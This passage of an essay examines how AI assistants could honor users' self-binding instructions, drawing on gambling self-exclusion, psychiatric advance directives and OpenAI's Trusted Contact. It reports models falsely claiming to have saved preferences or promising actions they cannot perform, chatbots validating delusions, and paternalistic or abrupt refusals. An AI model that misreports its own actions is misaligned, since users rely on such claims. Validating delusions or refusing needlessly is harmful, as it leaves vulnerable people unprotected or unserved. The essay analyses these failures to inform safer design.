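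The last objective looks safest because it allows only actions that no version of the person would regret compared with inaction. In the gambling example, if a refusal counts as inaction, the objective rules out both other replies because last month's gambler would prefer a refusal. But it would also rule them out if the gambler had never asked for a restriction, as long as the gambler might become cautious later. An assistant that refused whatever some possible later self might regret would be useless and very paternalistic. A refusal also isn't obviously inaction, because without an assistant the gambler would look up the odds. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice.

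Self-binding gives priority to the preferences a person has when well. The model can represent that choice but can't justify it. In another example, Bob initially dislikes conspiracy videos, but watching them makes him want more. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence can seem desirable if the same numbers are given a different story. If the videos were lessons that turned a reluctant pupil into a keen mathematician, most people would call it good teaching. Since the same numbers can describe either illness or education, the argument has to bring in capacity from outside the model.

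The model also has no direct way to represent how a person with one set of preferences would evaluate a change to another set, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation. This is a serious limitation for self-binding directives, because such a directive is mainly a preference about which of the person's own preferences should count.

Later papers mostly accept the problem but disagree about what to do. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that the cautious ParetoUD objective becomes trivial, and argues that influencing preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. It recommends that developers govern that influence responsibly without expecting a guarantee of neutrality. This seems right, since even a refusal influences the gambler, but developers still need to know which influences are acceptable.

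*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes of preference, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. To tell them apart, developers have to understand why the person changed. A gradual shift in someone's answers could mean that they have stopped deliberating carefully or that they have worked out what they think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that some changes come from drift or from a decision to live differently, so neither the old nor the new preferences are better informed. An assistant can't settle these conflicts by asking what the person would want if they knew more.

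According to *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), the studies it surveys share the intuition that alignment should respond to gradual changes in preferences and not stay anchored to a static snapshot. A self-binding directive is such a snapshot, but the person who wrote it deliberately asked others to keep to it. An assistant that always updated to the newest preference could not honor that request, but if it never updated, it would hold Alice to her diet for life.

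Nothing in Alice's story suggests that she lacks capacity. Under Parfit's general rule, she can release the assistant from her earlier request, so it should order the food, perhaps after reminding her what she asked for. The gambler is closer to Parfit's smoker, but asking for the odds on one football match is weak evidence of clouded judgment. The assistant would need stronger evidence, such as an evening spent chasing losses, to hold the gambler to last month's instruction on that ground.

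## How an assistant could honor a precommitment

Last month the gambler asked the assistant, in one sentence, to refuse any help with betting. The gambler didn't say when the request would end or how to cancel it, so the assistant has to guess how firmly the gambler meant it. Companies and psychiatrists have begun to design advance instructions that require less guessing.

### Trusted Contact

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adult ChatGPT users choose someone for the company to notify if the user seems at risk of suicide. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), and its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe the steps.

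1. The user names one adult in the settings and ticks a box to consent.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. Until they accept, the feature does nothing.
3. Automated systems look for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If they find it, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
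5. Trained staff review the situation, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
6. If the staff think it may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and encouraging them to check in. The message includes nothing the user wrote.

OpenAI promises to give the user the warning before it sends a conversation to these reviewers or notifies the contact. Trusted Contact has both notice and human review, the two safeguards that matter most before a company tells anyone about a user's state of mind.

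Users consent in advance, while well, to a disclosure they may not want in a crisis, but the feature doesn't bind them to that choice. According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, a user can remove the contact in the settings, with no mention of a waiting period or a need for anyone else's agreement. Someone who reads the warning could apparently remove the contact before the staff finish reading. The contact receives a brief notice of the removal, which might worry an attentive friend. Contacts can leave too, but a removal through customer support may take up to a week, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, so the feature can bind the contact for longer than the user.

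In September, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that the feature was hard to find. The reporter used ChatGPT but had never heard about the feature from the app, and neither had the reporter's editor. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it. When asked about the feature, ChatGPT's voice version suggested that it belonged to another app, and corrected itself only after the reporter insisted. OpenAI said the feature didn't yet work with voice. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who tried the feature, found it simple to set up but thought the steps might be harder to follow if she were very upset.

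OpenAI told NPR that adoption of Trusted Contact was good but gave no figures. It also said ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts. That is late for a precommitment, which people should make while they are well. Whiteside's organization runs support groups for people who have had suicidal thoughts, and members had asked for something they could set up in advance, while thinking clearly. A handful of testers is too few to show how many users know about the feature, but OpenAI could easily mention it at sign-up.

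### Instructions written while well

Trusted Contact covers only suicide, so the sleepless traveler's request for flights wouldn't trigger it. In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) review about 15 cases in which chatbots seemed to reinforce delusions. They suggest a broader safeguard, "digital advance statements" that build a patient's plan for preventing relapse into the way a chatbot behaves.

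The patient would write standing instructions, ideally with a clinician. Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, says these might include themes from earlier delusions, early warning signs, permission for the assistant to intervene gently if these reappear, and a message from the patient to themselves. The user who thinks newscasters can read their thoughts might have written, during a good month, "If I say the television is listening, don't agree with me. Show me my note from June." They could still reject the note, but they couldn't dismiss it as the company's opinion because they wrote it themselves.

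A plan for gentle intervention needs no strict rules on cancellation, because it mostly involves comments, which don't override anyone. We don't know whether such a plan works. The preprint of *Delusions by design?* calls for urgent trials, with patients and clinicians helping to design the protocols. The blogger valethrum, in *We Build Around It*, describes communities whose members already write safety plans with their AI companions, including safe words and steps for escalation, and carry them from one product to the next. The blogger also complains that sudden reminders to take a break can feel like rejection. One enthusiast's account is weak evidence that the plans work, but the complaint is a good reason to let people word their own reminders.

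Psychiatrists were considering how to use software with advance directives before chatbots became common. In *Psychiatric Advance Directives and Artificial Intelligence*, Mouchabac, Adrien and colleagues (2021) imagine a system that monitors data from a patient's phone for signs of relapse. The patient and clinician would agree on the signs, and the patient would choose which ones the system tracks and passes on. The system would advise the patient, the clinician and the patient's trusted person without replacing any of them, and a professional would have to validate its output.

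Mouchabac and colleagues worry mainly that the preference software infers may differ from the patient's real one. If a clinician then relies on that inference to decide whether the patient can currently express a preference, the mistake can reinforce itself until the real preference is permanently rejected. An assistant that predicts from old chats what the traveler "would want" carries the same risk. Yet Mouchabac and colleagues also think the software should be able to modify a directive when necessary. That would be a mistake for a self-binding directive, because the patient agreed to be held to particular words. Software could propose a change, but the patient should approve it while well.

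Phone data isn't ready to serve as a trigger on its own. *Using AI to Detect Psychosis Relapse*, a review of research up to January 2026, found only ten relevant studies, whose accuracy varied. Most used smartphones or wearable devices. *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* describes a British project, CONNECT, whose prediction algorithm is still in development.

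### Software as a health care agent

A patient could go further and appoint a chatbot to make medical decisions if they lose capacity, a scenario discussed in *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*. The chatbot might be a companion that has talked with the patient for years, or one that nobody has trained on the patient's values. The essay raises problems of bias, consent and family trust, and calls for legal clarity. In England and Wales, it is fairly clear that a chatbot can't currently be appointed, since the Mental Capacity Act lets only an individual aged 18 or over hold a power of attorney for health decisions.

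The idea appeals because people who can decide for a patient are scarce and often wrong about what the patient wants. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that they misrepresent the patient's wishes in about a third of cases. In the study, 15 people in Singapore aged 40 or over trained an AI agent on their preferences about resuscitation. Six couldn't name anyone they would trust to decide for them. The agent then made choices in five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and participants agreed with it 86.7 percent of the time.

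That figure doesn't show that software outperforms relatives. The participants judged the agent while they still had capacity, in the same session they trained it, and people may go along with a plausible answer. Resuscitation is also a single choice about a patient who can't speak, whereas a patient in mania may spend all night trying to persuade the agent to change its decision.

Some participants wanted an agent that decides only with a human's approval, and others wanted one that defends their recorded wishes. Defending recorded wishes seems the better role in psychiatry. An assistant could find P's directive at night, when his relatives are asleep, and show the hospital exactly what he wrote, but a person who is accountable for the decision should make it.

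### Four strengths of binding

A person who writes an advance instruction also has to decide how hard it will be to cancel. Gambling law has working examples of nearly every option.

| When the person can cancel | Existing example | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Trusted Contact | Forgetting an earlier decision | Any impulse can undo it |
| After a delay | British online gamblers can lower a deposit limit immediately but must wait 24 hours to raise it | Impulses that pass | A wish that outlasts the delay |
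| With another person's agreement | Swiss law involves a specialist before a gambling ban ends | Longer episodes that an outsider can recognize | The other person may be absent, biased or easily persuaded |
| Not until expiry | GAMSTOP, Britain's online self-exclusion scheme | Repeated attempts to argue one's way out | No exit for someone who has really reconsidered |

*Four strengths of binding.*

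Self-exclusion, in which gamblers ask companies to turn them away, is probably the largest real experiment in precommitment. A person who registers with GAMSTOP chooses a ban of six months, one year or five years from every online gambling company licensed in Great Britain. They can't end the ban early, and after the chosen period it continues until they ask to lift it and then wait a day.

Evidence from Missouri's casino exclusion list suggests that signing up may matter more than enforcement. For a study published in 2010, Sarah Nelson and colleagues interviewed 113 people four to ten years after they joined the list. Most gambled less than before and had fewer problems. But half of those who tried to re-enter a Missouri casino succeeded, and the researchers credited the benefits more to enrollment than to the casinos' checks. The study can't show how much enrollment itself helped, because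 people who join such a list have usually decided to stop and might have cut down anyway. Still, it makes weakly enforced commitments look more useful than one might expect.

A company can refuse a bet from anyone on these lists, even if that person still has capacity. This seems to conflict with the rule that people of sound mind can generally release others from a promise. But a casino that turns a customer away only withholds its own service, as the customer asked, whereas a hospital enforcing a directive may inject someone who is objecting. So it is reasonable to let capable people bind themselves quite firmly when they ask only for a narrow refusal that ends on a fixed date. An instruction that lets an assistant contact others or block access to all of someone's money needs either an easy way to cancel it or good evidence of incapacity.

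If the gambler can revoke the instruction at once, the assistant answers tonight's request for the match odds by reminding the gambler what they asked for earlier and why, and then gives the odds if they still want them. This protects a gambler who had forgotten, or who hesitates after reading their own words, but not one who types "yes" without reading the reminder.

With a 24-hour delay, the assistant refuses tonight and tells the gambler to ask again tomorrow if they still want to cancel. By then the match is over. A gambler who had truly reconsidered misses one evening's betting, while one acting on impulse may have lost interest. The cancellation should require this second request, as raising a deposit limit does in Britain. Otherwise the gambler could cancel every morning in case they wanted to bet later. A delay won't stop someone who plans a day ahead, and the gambler can nearly always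 find another match to bet on.

If the instruction requires the gambler's brother to agree, the outcome depends on what he knows and what motivates him. He may know something the assistant doesn't, such as that the gambler borrowed rent money on Monday. He may also agree because he is tired of being asked, or refuse because he enjoys being in charge. The instruction should name a substitute in case he dies or falls out with the gambler.

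If the gambler chose six months without cancellation, the assistant refuses until the period ends, even if the gambler is calm and well. The wording of the commitment therefore matters. "Any help with betting" should cover odds and tips, but if it also covers last night's score, the gambler may find the assistant useless and abandon it. The gambler can also quickly look up the odds online, so the refusal is much weaker than a ban that every licensed company has to enforce.

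The gambler never chose among these options, and an assistant shouldn't infer the strictest one from a single sentence. It should therefore give the reminder and then the odds, unless other evidence suggests that the gambler's judgment has failed. The assistant could have avoided the problem last month by asking, "If you change your mind, should I make you wait a day?" For gambling, a one-day delay seems the best default to offer, because it inconveniences a capable person so little.

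### A specimen directive

Suppose the Iceland traveler has bipolar disorder, took the trip, spent months recovering and paying for it, and is now well. They want their assistant, which can buy things with their card, to help next time, so they write it these instructions.

| Part | What the traveler writes |
|---|---|
| Evidence of capacity | I wrote this on March 3 with Dr. Osei, after four months without symptoms. She saw me alone, and her signed note records how I explained each part back to her. I reread it on April 3 and confirmed it. |
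| Trigger | Within three days, I mention two nights with under four hours' sleep, and I also ask you to buy either travel leaving within 48 hours or anything else over $500. Religion, philosophy and good moods don't count. |
| Permitted at once | Tell me the trigger has occurred and ask if there is an ordinary reason. Show me my note. Delay the payment for up to 12 hours. Text my sister Ana: "Please call me. I asked for this message in advance." |
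| Permitted if someone confirms | Keep delaying the payment, for up to three days in all. |
| Forbidden | Hiding fares or pretending a flight is full. Showing anyone my chats. Using this directive to contact my employer or the police. Canceling things I have already bought. Refusing to talk to me. Delaying payment for food, rent, medicine, a lawyer or somewhere safe to sleep. |
| Who confirms | Ana, after speaking to me. If she doesn't answer within two hours, the nurse on call at my clinic. Either of them can end a delay immediately. |
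| Expiry | March 3 next year, unless I sign again. |
| Revocation | Normally at once, without anyone being told. During a delay, only when it ends or when a clinician at my clinic finds that I can make this decision. |

*Specimen directive. The people and figures are invented.*

As under the Dutch rules, the traveler can't cancel the directive during the episode it covers, but here the restriction lasts three days at most. It also affects only payments the assistant makes. Because the card still works everywhere else, the directive doesn't need a finding of incapacity. Ana can recognize that her sibling is behaving as they did before the last episode, but she isn't qualified to assess capacity. If the traveler wanted the bank to freeze the card, a clinician should have to make that assessment first.

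The trigger uses hours and dollars because a model that has joined in a delusional conversation may be a poor judge of it. In an example from Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, recognizes the danger when a distressed user mentions self-harm but validates the same act as meaningful when the user describes it in delusional terms. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) found that in long conversations, some models adopted the worldview of the earlier dialogue, while safer ones drew on the relationship to redirect the user and admitted their own past mistakes. A separate program can check the trigger using only the reported sleep, the departure time and the price.

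The ban on refusing to talk comes from a concern Morrin and colleagues raise about chatbots that abruptly stop talking when a subject such as suicide comes up. In psychotherapy, premature or imposed endings are associated with worse outcomes, and callers to crisis lines often improve during the call. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's refusal does similar harm, but the assistant doesn't need to take that risk when delaying one payment is enough.

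### A correct trigger and a false one

At 1 a.m. on a Thursday in October, the traveler writes that they haven't slept for two nights, feel incredible, and want a $1,400 ticket to Iceland for Friday. This meets both conditions. The assistant lists the fares, explains that the directive applies, and asks whether there is an ordinary reason. The traveler replies, "I don't need sleep anymore." The assistant shows them the note from March, which reads, "It felt exactly this good last time. Call Ana before you buy anything." It then texts Ana.

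Ana is asleep. At three the assistant contacts the nurse on call, who phones the traveler but gets no answer. At seven Ana wakes, calls, hears her sibling talking too fast to interrupt, and confirms. The delay now runs until one o'clock on Sunday morning. The traveler orders the assistant to cancel the directive, and it explains when the delay ends and who can end it sooner.

The traveler can still book on the airline's website with the same card, so the directive may not prevent the trip. But Ana would have a day to get them to the clinic before the plane leaves. Without the directive, she might have heard about the trip only after they landed. The fixed list of steps also helps the assistant act on what it notices. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots spotted distress well but often failed to refer users to help.

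The false trigger comes in June, when the traveler's father has a stroke in Chicago. The traveler stays up for two nights waiting for news and then asks the assistant to buy a $700 flight for the morning, which meets both conditions again. The traveler mentions the stroke, but the assistant can't verify it, and a person in a manic episode could tell an equally convincing story. So the assistant texts Ana, who is at their father's bedside. She confirms the story within five minutes, and the assistant buys the ticket.

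In a worse case, Ana has switched off her phone in the hospital and the nurse is busy. The assistant may then delay the payment for 12 hours, and the traveler will miss the flight unless they book it themselves. Booking it would take perhaps ten minutes and make them very angry on one of the worst nights of their life. The traveler accepted that risk in March, but might reasonably decide in July that 12 hours is too long. Cutting the delay to four hours would help more than adding an exception for family emergencies, because anyone can claim to have one.

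### When the assistant can't keep its promise

An assistant may agree to an instruction that it has no means of carrying out. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Commitments* with 293 requests, such as asking a chatbot to remember a shellfish allergy for next time. Four small open models had no tools and no information about what they could do after the conversation. In 45.9 percent of replies, they promised something impossible or claimed to have done something they hadn't. For requests to remember something, the rate was 82 percent. A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4 percent of replies, but it was also the judge, so it graded its own replies. The judge tended to overcount failures, but after correcting for that, the small models' overall rate was still at least 31.5 percent.

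The gambler made this kind of request. If an assistant without memory answers "I'll refuse from now on", it does more harm than if it admits it will forget, because the gambler may think the matter is settled and never register with GAMSTOP.

Even with a memory tool, the small models still said in 10.4 percent of replies that they had saved a preference when they hadn't. Tang and colleagues found that telling models without tools that they had none cut the failure rate to 25 percent. Checking each reply and rewriting the bad ones cut it to about 3 percent. But rewriting only makes the reply honest about what the assistant can't do, and the traveler still needs the payment delayed. To largely avoid this failure, the product should store the directive and enforce the delay with ordinary software outside the model. It should also show the traveler the saved copy and let them rehearse the trigger,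 both when they sign and whenever the company changes the model.

### Switching to another product

A person who dislikes a refusal can switch to a different assistant. The traveler can copy the directive into every product they use while they are well, as valethrum's communities do with their plans, but during an episode they may install a new product that doesn't contain the directive.

GAMSTOP deals with this by making every licensed company check the same list. A shared list of people with bipolar disorder would do the same for assistants, but people could lose jobs or insurance if it leaked, and few would sign up. A spending limit at the bank is a better partial remedy because it applies whichever assistant makes the purchase, and the person needn't mention an illness to set it. Nothing comparable exists for conversation. If the believer's usual chatbot won't agree about the newscasters,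 they can probably find another that will.

### A directive dictated by an abuser

An abusive partner could stand over someone while they write a precommitment. It might list a request for a bus ticket or a separate bank account as a trigger, and name the partner as the person to notify. Because it would look like a careful plan, every later attempt to escape would seem to be a symptom.

The specimen has some protection against this. Dr. Osei sees the traveler alone, the assistant may never delay payment for a lawyer or a safe place to sleep, and outside an active delay the traveler can cancel without anyone knowing. Someone other than Ana can also end a delay. A company could require all of these safeguards whenever a directive lets an assistant hold money or contact someone. But even in a private interview, a frightened person may repeat what they were told to say, and many people have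 no clinician to see.

Trusted Contact limits what an abuser can learn, since the message contains no chat details. But the notice of removal could be dangerous, because it tells a controlling partner that the user has removed them. OpenAI has a reason for sending it, since a friend who didn't know they had been removed might wait for an alert that would never come. A reasonable compromise would be for every contact's role to expire after a year, with the same neutral message for removal and expiry. A user who feared their partner's reaction could then let the role expire. Someone who needs to leave this week can't wait for that, and would be safer opening a new account on a device the partner can't reach.

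### Company rules that outrank the user

Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, a user's later instruction overrides an earlier one, so the user can immediately revoke a directive typed into an ordinary chat, even one labeled "irrevocable." A developer can prevent this by offering the directive as a setting and enforcing it through developer instructions, which outrank the user's messages. This needn't conflict with OpenAI's newer warning about models that privately decide what someone "really" wants, because the traveler made the decision openly and in writing.

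Some company rules override a directive no matter how the developer stores it. Suppose the traveler adds, "Never mention crisis lines to me, because they make me feel like a case." OpenAI's rules on self-harm have root authority, so the assistant may mention one anyway. The company may also contact the police about a threat to someone else, even if the traveler has forbidden it. Users have no remedy for this, and they probably shouldn't have one where other people are in danger. The company can at least check the directive when the user signs it, mark the clauses it won't follow, and tell the user if a later rule change affects the rest. A traveler who learns in March that the assistant won't follow the clause about crisis lines can ask Ana to call instead.
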